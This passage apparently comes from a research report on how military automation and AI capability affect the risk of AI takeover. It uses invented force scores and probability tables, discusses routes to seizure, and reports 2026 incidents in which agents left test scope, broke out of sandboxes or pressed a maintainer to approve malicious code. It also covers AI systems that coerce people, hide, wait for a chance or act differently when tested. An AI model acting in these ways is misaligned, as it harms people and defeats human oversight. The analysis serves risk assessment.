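Automating some of the upkeep would slow the losses. If the loss rate falls in proportion to the sustainment score, endurance is 20 days divided by (1 − sustainment). A fleet would last about 22 days with Force A's score of 0.1, 40 days with Force B's 0.5, and 200 days with Force C's 0.9. The increase from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 160 days, compared with 18 for the equal increase from 0.1 to 0.5.

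The Afghan air force lost much of its aircraft maintenance in 2021, when the United States withdrew the contractors who provided it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*, the share of Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June, and the share of AC-208 light attack planes that were ready fell from 93 to 63 percent. Black Hawk readiness halved in roughly a month while AC-208 readiness fell by about a third, so an analyst would need a separate halving time for each type of machine.

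This was an imperfect test of removal because the contractors left during a Taliban offensive, and SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, blamed the combined effect of the two. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) reports that the air force carried out 491 attacks in June and was pushing aircraft and crews beyond their limits. Some mechanics also stayed. In 2020 Afghan maintainers could do around 40 percent of the work themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*. SIGAR (2021) had already listed dependence on contractors among the air force's problems in a January audit.

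Stockpiles delay a production bottleneck in much the same way. Suppose Force A has 60 days' worth of munitions and its factories normally make as much as it uses. Without workers, the factories would still make a tenth of that, so the stock would last about 67 days. In a 30-day seizure, the low production score would not matter. Spare parts are less useful to an AI system than spare drones, because a person has to fit them. An analyst should therefore record stocks alongside the scores and note whether people, AI systems or both could use them.

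### People who would keep working

The removal test assumes that everyone in an activity stops working, but an AI system may need only a few of them to continue, and it could pay, deceive or threaten those few to keep them working.

The scores don't show how many people an AI system would have to win over. A shell plant with one manual step scores 0 whether the step takes one worker or a thousand, but one worker is much easier to bribe or frighten than a thousand. For each bottleneck, the analyst should therefore record how many people would have to cooperate to remove it, and how easily others could replace them.

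In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes a similar point about AI in general. She thinks AI systems could become independent of people partly by manipulating or coercing some people into providing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. AI systems might also keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

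In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated how long production and sustainment will remain bottlenecks. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems, with their factories, mines, power plants and robots, could keep increasing their numbers after every human had died. She thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, and she wrote in a January post that it might happen within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

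Self-sufficiency in this sense demands more than Route 2 does. An AI system that has to hold one country for a year can run on existing chips, but one that has to multiply indefinitely must mine quartz, make silicon wafers and build new chip factories. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone.

Lee argues that today's humanoid robots can't match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

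News from factories and warehouses in 2026 gives Lee's side some support. Yicai's Chinese-language article *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026) quotes a manager whose company bought robot hands that broke after about 50 lifts of a 5-kilogram load. The manufacturer, Inspire Robots, called the case unrepresentative and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. An engineering head at the warehouse robot company Geek+ said leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, while a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. At that rate, a hand wears out in one to two months. A robot mechanic might therefore get through a 30-day seizure on one pair, but it would need six to twelve pairs a year and so would depend on a factory that makes them.

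Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is lowering the price of robot hands, but that developers have yet to prove the hands can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost. Demonstration videos don't settle this, because a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

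Lee considers repair a separate obstacle from dexterity. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. His example of slow scaling is Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough.

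Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots as good as human bodies existed and production doubled every year. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but he thinks nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough for that. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers what would happen after a leap in robot abilities. Manufacturers would still have to build each robot, while software can be copied.

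**Tacit knowledge.** Much of what skilled workers know is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on that work, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by experiment. At an arms depot, the best evidence of how much the work depends on unwritten knowledge would be how long a new crew takes to restore normal output after experienced mechanics leave.

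Cotra asks about a weaker milestone, in which AI systems direct a thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee expects some version of this to be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs that still need a person are so scattered. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track that number as it shrinks, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

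The two positions imply different bottlenecks. If Cotra is right, the main limit is what AI systems can do. Scores for production and sustainment could rise quickly once AI improves and companies deploy it, so a low score today would offer only brief reassurance. If Lee is right, the difficulty of automating dexterous work, repairs and scattered manual jobs will block Route 2 for decades. An AI system would have to use Route 1, and the limit after the seizure would be whether millions of people obeyed, which Lee hopes they would refuse to do.

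Cotra would look for any kind of automation taking over more of the steps in making chips and generating power, while Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, because he expects specialized machines to keep leaving a small part of each job to a person.

### Substitution and the worst-measured score

Under the minimum rule, a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another, but new drones can partly replace repairs. The analyst can allow for this by putting production and sustainment under an OR gate labeled "keep enough drones working." This doesn't change the results for Forces A, B and C, because each has the same score on both measures. If Force C's sustainment were 0.2 instead of 0.9, its Route 3 score would be 0.2 with an AND gate and 0.9 with an OR gate. Partial substitution, with σ at 0.5, would give 0.33. The analyst has to know how the force replaces its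 losses before choosing among these three methods.

Route 1 leaves less room for substitution. An AI system might make up for low autonomy by sending forged orders to human operators. If forged orders worked perfectly on Force C, autonomy would no longer matter, but the route's score would still be 0.1 because commanders could stop nine tenths of the force.

A bottleneck may also attract effort to remove it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation over all tasks, when in practice the incentives to improve the bottleneck tasks would be intense. An AI system planning a takeover would have the same incentive, so an analyst should estimate how quickly someone could raise the lowest score as well as how low it is now. Coey also suggests that better machines may make the people on bottleneck tasks more productive.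 In a depot, that could reduce the number of mechanics an AI system had to control, even if the sustainment score stayed at 0.

Measurement error is a more serious problem for the minimum rule than for an average. Suppose Force B's true scores are all 0.5, and an analyst's five estimates are each off by about 0.1, independently of one another. The lowest estimate will usually be too low and will average about 0.38, so Force B would look safer on Route 2 than it is. The error is much smaller when one measure is clearly the lowest, as integration is for Force A on Route 1.

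Integration and absence of human control are among the hardest measures to score for real forces from public evidence, and they are the bottlenecks on Route 1 for Forces A and C respectively. Suppose an inspector could establish only that Force C's absence of human control was between 0 and 0.6. Its Route 1 score would then be between 0 and 0.2, because autonomy would cap it at 0.2. The arithmetic mean would vary less, from 0.48 to 0.60, only because it gives the unknown measure a fifth of the weight. To narrow the Route 1 range, the inspector would have to test Force C's off-switches. A more accurate count of its factory robots would not help.

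## How the answer depends on the AI capability assumed

Force A scores 0.6 on Route 1 however capable the AI system trying to seize it is. A weak chatbot would probably fail, because it would have to break into the command network, choose when to act, hide its preparations from the officers and change its plan when something went wrong. A system that was a better strategist than any general might succeed with Force A, and might also do so with a force that scored far lower.

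The same level of military automation can be harmless with one AI system and dangerous with another. Much of the disagreement about how much military automation matters arises because people have different systems in mind. Some expect AI that could build whatever force it needed, while others expect AI that could only use machines that already existed. Still others think an attacker's ability means little unless it is compared with the defender's.

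### AI that could make its own force

Current military automation matters least to people who expect AI far beyond human ability. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a system with "cognitive superpowers." It could hack into software across the world, manipulate people, plan better than any human, and design weapons that were quick and cheap to build yet strong enough to overpower human armies. Such a system could begin a takeover in a country whose army scored zero on all five automation measures.

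This view assumes that AI will become far better than people at invention and strategy, and that better ideas can replace most of the factories, workers and years normally needed to build a new army.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this view in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares it to a country of 50 million geniuses, which he thinks would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses would have no bodies, but replies that they could take over existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build their own robots. He adds that they might not need a physical presence at all, since people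 already do a great deal for others they have never met.

Some of these replies still depend on existing automation. An AI system can take over self-driving cars only in a country that has them, and it can't build a fleet without factories. Amodei acknowledges in his definition that the physical world may slow such a system down. If a factory needs six months to retool, an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person still has to wait six months, though it can do the equivalent of 50 years of planning in that time.

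### AI that needs a force that already exists

If AI is instead about as able as skilled people, and building a new army would take long enough for a government to notice, the AI system's best chance would be to seize machines that the armed forces already own. The scores on Route 1 would then be decisive.

The Forethought coup study supports part of this view, since all its paths to a coup with military AI use machines already in service, except the secret build-out. But the study assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, cyber offense and other skills useful for seizing power, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers completely. Its claim that a partly automated military could be enough for a coup is about AI of that kind. A system with the skills of an ordinary hacker might never get control of the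 part of the military it needed.

Karnofsky's 2022 argument is the main challenge to the idea that near-human AI needs existing weapons. He assumes a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but no better. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. He thinks this many copies could threaten civilization even if none were a genius.

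Forethought reaches similar numbers by a different method. It expects the largest AI company to have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of it. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker does.

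The copies would still be running on servers that people could unplug or bomb, so Cold Takes suggests that they would first need a "headquarters," property where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting it for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. From there they could earn money, recruit more helpers and make weapons. Defending the headquarters could be fairly easy if AI systems already operated many drones, but Karnofsky doesn't think the plan requires that. The AI systems in his scenario begin on Route 4, with human helpers, and move to Route 3 when they start making weapons.

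Karnofsky calls his account of the headquarters speculative, and its weakest point is how long the plan would take. Hundreds of millions of extra engineers could finish a design much sooner, but they couldn't make concrete set faster. The present state of the armed forces would matter little if the AI systems could stay hidden or defended for several years, but if governments would find them within months, the AI systems would need weapons that already existed.

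### Defenders with capable AI

Both views so far focus on the attacker. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that defenders would have better technology too. He was replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI system kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. He complains that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest could at least install air filters and sensors in buildings.

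He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The defense wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI system that already had a powerful position might not risk that position on an attack that could partly fail.

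Buterin's argument has three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must also be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. Finally, it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense. The first two preconditions relate directly to the military measures. A country that runs all its drones through one network scores high on integration, but it has also given up much of the local independence that Buterin's argument requires.

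Buterin admits that his case is speculative, that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline. His arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, though he finds it easier to see how to defend against those on equal terms.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the online discussion that followed, Kokotajlo (2025) doubts that defenders would keep up. He thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too big, and that the defenders' AI may also be misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup study, adds that several misaligned systems might cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson replies that deploying new physical infrastructure widely takes years, so defenders six months behind could still cope.

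Whether a six-month lead in hacking is too long depends partly on how automated the armed forces already are. The lead could decide the outcome if an attacker can seize an automated army in three days, because defenders would have almost no time to catch up. They would have years if the attacker had to build its own factories.

The worry that defensive AI may itself be misaligned is harder to answer. If a government's defensive AI comes from the same few companies as the attacking AI, and perhaps was trained on the same data, it may share the attacker's aims. An analyst should count only AI that would actually work for the defense.

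### Capability and automation in one table

The table below gives invented probabilities of success for an AI system that tries to take power. The system has no weapons when an attempt starts, so each probability covers both getting access to force and winning with it. "Low" automation means that the automation measures the system's route to power depends on are around 0.1, and "high" means they are around 0.9. The table assumes that defenders have no AI nearly as capable as the attacker's.

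| AI system that tries | Low automation | High automation | Added by automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-level | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Expert-level | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Far superhuman | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Military automation adds most to takeover risk in the middle row, where AI is expert-level. Present-level AI would fail in nearly every attempt, however good the drones were. Far superhuman AI would usually succeed without them. Expert-level AI could use an automated army but would struggle to create one, so its chances depend heavily on whether one already exists.

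An analyst who doesn't know which kind of AI system would make the attempt can average the rows, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she gives the three rows probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With low automation, the average is:

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 ≈ 0.087

With high automation, the weighted average is about 0.186. A colleague who expects faster progress weights the rows 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and gets averages of about 0.326 and 0.453.

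The two analysts agree on every number in the table, but automation roughly doubles her estimate of the risk and raises his by about two fifths. Their disagreement about AI also affects the estimate more than automation does. Switching from her beliefs about AI to his adds 0.24 to the risk when automation is low, while automating the army adds only 0.10 to her estimate.

More than 90% of her figure for low automation comes from far superhuman AI, which she thinks is the least likely case. If she ruled it out and moved its probability of 0.1 to the expert level, her averages would be 0.009 for low automation and 0.126 for high automation, so automation would multiply the risk by almost 15. That might be reasonable for a forecast covering the next year, but it would be much harder to defend for one covering the next 30 years.

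Buterin's objection would change the figures in the bottom row. A far superhuman attacker facing loyal AI almost as capable as itself might have chances closer to those in the expert-level row, where automation matters a great deal. If the defenders' AI sided with the attacker, its chances would go back to 0.80 or more.

### What a system can do and what it has been given

The rows of the table describe what an AI system can do, and the columns describe the machines within its reach. Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on the "state of vulnerability," in which only a catalyst is missing. They separate a system's capabilities and behavioral tendencies from its affordances, permissions and deployment context. The deployment context is the system's task and the place where it does that task. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps choose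 targets both work in a military setting, but only the second has a high-stakes deployment context.

Suppose a system schedules repairs in one of Force A's depots. Its deployment context is maintenance planning for an armed force, and its connection to the drones is an affordance. Its permissions might let it read their fault reports but not send them orders. If the army moved the same system to a headquarters and let it issue orders, the danger could rise sharply even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

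Integration corresponds roughly to affordances, since it records which weapons a single system could reach. Absence of human control overlaps with permissions, because its score is lower when a weapon needs a person's approval to fire. None of the five measures records the deployment context. Two forces with identical scores could differ in whether any AI system is in a position to send an order, so an analyst should also list the AI systems in each force and their tasks.

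According to Stix and colleagues, researchers disagree about which capabilities a system needs to cause a loss of control, what smaller skills make up each capability, and how good a system has to be at them. For example, they dispute whether an AI system must be able to copy itself to survive on its own. Researchers also have no agreed way to count capabilities that are dangerous only in combination. "Expert-level" is a crude label too, because a system could hack better than any person and still be a poor judge of which officers would resist a takeover.

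A country can enter the state of vulnerability when people give a system too much access, perhaps because a rival has done so, or when the system obtains more access by itself. The five scores should reveal the first but could miss the second. For example, a system could persuade an administrator to widen its permissions, and an inspection the week before would have found nothing wrong. The more capable the system, the less its original permissions limit it, which is one reason the two columns of the table are so close in the bottom row.

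Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and never giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. In the invented table, such limits would help most against expert-level AI, which can exploit the access it has but often can't gain more on its own. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much more advanced systems might get around the limits or persuade people to remove them.

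### Why capability and automation rise together

Better AI gives armed forces reasons to automate, but the averages above treat AI capability and military automation separately. Stix and colleagues expect AI to keep improving while the economic and strategic rewards for using it in sensitive places grow. Forethought expects competition to increase these rewards within armed forces. If millions of AI researchers were inventing new weapons, a country that kept its old ones for safety could quickly fall behind.

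Cotra sees an even closer connection. On Planned Obsolescence, she argues that if AI could run the whole chain of mines, power plants and chip factories better than people can, it would have mastered so many physical skills that it would also win practically any physical contest with a measurable result. War is such a contest, so a country with such AI would have little military reason to keep human soldiers. Before that point, the link could be looser, because an army may take years to replace its tanks, while a company can release a better model to millions of users in a day.

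This connection makes automation a stronger warning sign than it is a cause. Suppose the first analyst imagines 100 possible futures, divided among the three levels of AI according to her beliefs, and thinks armies are more often highly automated where AI is better:

| AI level | Futures | With high automation |
|---|---|---|
| Present-level | 60 | 6 |
| Expert-level | 30 | 15 |
| Far superhuman | 10 | 9 |

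In the 30 futures with high automation, a takeover attempt has an average 0.42 chance of success. In the other 70, the average is 0.016. A highly automated army is therefore a strong warning sign. But if the governments in those 30 futures removed the automation and their AI stayed just as capable, the average would fall only to 0.25, so most of the difference between the two groups comes from the AI's capability.

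The same connection makes any fixed threshold unreliable. The table below applies the invented chances to Route 1, assuming the chance of success rises linearly as a force's Route 1 score goes from 0.1 to 0.9.

| AI system that tries | Force A (0.6) | Force B (0.5) | Force C (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-level | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Expert-level | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Far superhuman | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

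Suppose a government wants a warning whenever a takeover attempt would have at least a 5 percent chance of success. With present-level AI, none of the three forces would trigger the warning. With expert-level AI, any force scoring above about 0.19 would trigger it, and with far superhuman AI, every force would. A threshold of 0.7, chosen while AI was weak, would give no warning about Forces A and B after AI reached the expert level.

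Better AI can also raise the scores without any new equipment, since it might improvise around a missing worker or keep a drone fighting after its pilot has gone. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing a system's limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. For a military threshold, the release of a much better AI model should count as such a change, even if the army hasn't bought anything.

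### AI capability in late 2026

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can finish. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year and reach a full year's work around mid-2028.

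These gains are strongest where a computer can check the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, when the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own everyday work, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

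AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thinks AI probably caused much of the increase, though it found no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that if AI agents had to do all the research, progress would stop within weeks, though she wouldn't be shocked to learn that they could already keep it going slowly.

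A takeover would draw on both hacking and judgment about how people will react. Hacking is fairly easy to check, because an intruder soon learns whether a stolen password works. Judging whether a general would resist, or whether the public would believe a forged announcement, is much harder to check, and an AI system would get few chances to practice. The system's weaker judgment is therefore somewhat reassuring about the takeover as a whole, but much less so about the hacking that would begin it.

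Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between these practical machines and the humanoids that attract headlines.

Humanoid sales are growing quickly from a small base. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, but theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes a robotics founder's estimate that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, of which only a few thousand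 are doing real work. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in humanoid robotics, earned just $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

The most encouraging result for robot makers comes from the California company Figure, which tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version not first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behavior. The scoring was strict, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language article *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention counted as failure. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the robots elsewhere on all three chores: tidying, making beds and folding towels.

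A success rate of 56 percent is far below what a repair depot needs. If a repair required five steps, each as hard for a robot as one of these chores, and failures were independent, the robot would finish about one repair in 18 without help. But the jump from 9 to 56 percent suggests that better training can quickly improve what existing robot bodies can do, as Cotra expects.

The evidence firmly places current systems in the present-level row for physical work, because robots can't yet replace the mechanics and factory workers on whom most forces depend. It also supports that row for strategy and judgment, but less firmly, because it comes from a few tests of office and research work, none of which resembled a coup. For hacking and other work whose results can be checked, the present-level row may already be too low. It is also unclear which row fits unreleased models. Kinniment, Shetty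 and colleagues (2026) tested only public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

An analyst could reasonably give the present-level row most of the weight in a forecast for the next few months. A ten-year forecast would need to give the other two rows much more weight, because three more years of tenfold annual growth would take the length of checkable tasks from a week to about a thousand weeks. Robots are improving from a lower base, so AI may plan and hack at an expert level while people still do most of the repairs. In that case Route 1, which needs no automated factories or depots, would become dangerous before Routes 2 and 3.

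## From measurements to a probability, a warning level and a report

A force that an AI system could easily seize does no harm unless some system tries to seize it. The last calculation therefore has two terms:

P(takeover) = P(an AI system tries to take power) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

The first term combines two of the four factors, a capable system and a power-seeking aim. The second combines the other two, access to force and success. The analyst who averaged over three levels of AI capability got 0.087 for the second term with low automation and 0.186 with high automation. Suppose she thinks the chance of an attempt within ten years could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20.

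| Chance of an attempt | Chance of takeover, low automation | Chance of takeover, high automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 |
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.037 |

Automation roughly doubles the result in every row, while the assumption about attempts changes it twentyfold. All these numbers are invented, but if real ones were similar, two people who agreed on every measurement of automation could still disagree twentyfold about the risk, and more accurate measurements would not reduce that disagreement.

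Automation would still matter, because avoiding high automation would halve the risk whichever row is right. If the analyst ruled out far superhuman AI, the effect of automation would grow from twofold to almost fifteenfold, nearly as large as the effect of varying the assumptions about attempts across their whole range. A government also has much more control over how it automates its army than over what AI systems around the world will try to do.

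### A system that waits

An AI system that seeks power may wait until it can win, in which case the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds are not independent. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, armies are barely automated, the chance of an attempt is 0.01, and an attempt would have a 0.02 chance of success. In the other, armies are highly automated, the chance of an attempt is 0.19, and an attempt would have a 0.30 chance of success. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt (0.10) by the average chance of success (0.16) gives a takeover probability of 0.016. The correct figure is 0.029, because nearly all the attempts happen in the highly automated future, where they are more likely to succeed.

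The formula still holds if the second term is the chance of success in cases where a system tries, which is 0.29 in this example. But automation now raises both terms. It makes success 15 times as likely and a takeover 285 times as likely, so the earlier table could badly understate automation's effect because it holds the chance of an attempt fixed across each row.

Waiting also makes the absence of takeover attempts hard to interpret. People could see years without an attempt either because no AI system wanted power or because one did and was waiting for a better chance. But waiting is risky for the system, because its developer might discover its aims or replace it with a newer model that doesn't share them. A system that expected to be replaced next month might make an attempt that was unlikely to succeed, and its failure would give people a warning.

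### AI systems that exceed their authority

No AI system is known to have tried to take over a country, but in 2026 developers and evaluators reported many cases of systems doing things nobody had authorized. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that seven models made 122 runs, 10 of which went outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to the company's own model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs. The other six models went outside the scope in one of their 79 runs combined.

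In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The incident happened under unusual conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that if you ask an AI system to hack, it hacks, and that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, was more worried. He pointed out that agents from several developers keep choosing methods their operators never authorized, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

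The follow-up investigation gives Hobbhahn some support. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, which could make the attacks look like a mistake. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

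Nine runs in 43 is about 21 percent, but other counts give far lower rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only four such cases, or one in 120 million.

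In the formula, the chance of an attempt means the chance that at least one system makes an attempt within ten years, during which AI systems will carry out an enormous number of tasks. The figures of 21 percent and one in 120 million are rates per run, so neither should be used for it. Using 21 percent would give a 1.8 percent chance of takeover with low automation, and using one in 120 million would give a chance of less than one in a billion.

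The rates also change quickly from one model to the next. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for testing software), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

That improvement may be smaller than it looks, because models increasingly recognize tests. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Takeover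 risk depends on how a system would act once it controlled an army, and that might differ from its good behavior under observation.

Breaking a rule also falls far short of seizing a country. Chin and colleagues distinguish levels of control, and point out that people who lose control at a lower level have not necessarily lost it at a higher one. AISI lost control of what an agent did during a test but could still end the test. The agent was apparently trying to finish the exercise, not to take over Britain.

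METR has come closer to assessing a first step toward takeover. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust, and it expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. This is a judgment about what was possible and doesn't give a rate of attempts.

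Evidence of this kind can justify changing an estimate without determining the new value. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. An analyst who had put the chance of an attempt near 0.01 might likewise raise it, but the incidents don't show whether to raise it to 0.02 or 0.10.

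### Getting numbers without past cases

Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by asking experts, breaking the event into steps, or using the record of a similar event.

**Expert estimates.** In a structured exercise, several experts answer the same question separately, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The question has to define the event and the period precisely, or the experts will estimate different things. Many people find words easier than numbers, so British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities. "Likely," for example, means roughly 55 to 75 percent.

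The yardstick is too coarse for takeover risk because its lowest phrase, "remote chance," covers everything from 0 to about 5 percent, including all six results in the table above. Kempkey and colleagues use the yardstick in their study of war and AI risk. They warn that when they call an increase "highly likely," they mean they are confident that the risk would rise, but the rise could still be tiny.

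**Chains of conditional probabilities.** In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by listing four safeguards that could prevent it. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might lead it to spare humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail.

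The philosophers estimate each safeguard's chance of failing on the assumption that the earlier ones have already failed. The four chances can therefore be multiplied, even if the safeguards are related. For example, if each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. If the four chances are equal, each must be below about 32 percent to bring the chance of destruction below 1 percent.

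People estimating whether oversight would work easily forget to assume that AI has become extremely powerful and has goals hostile to people. Oversight is the last safeguard and matters only in that case. An expert who pictures today's fairly cooperative models instead will probably give an estimate that is too optimistic.

A figure from this chain can't be used as a probability of takeover either. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Under the definition used for armed forces, that future is a takeover if people did not want it and can't reverse it.

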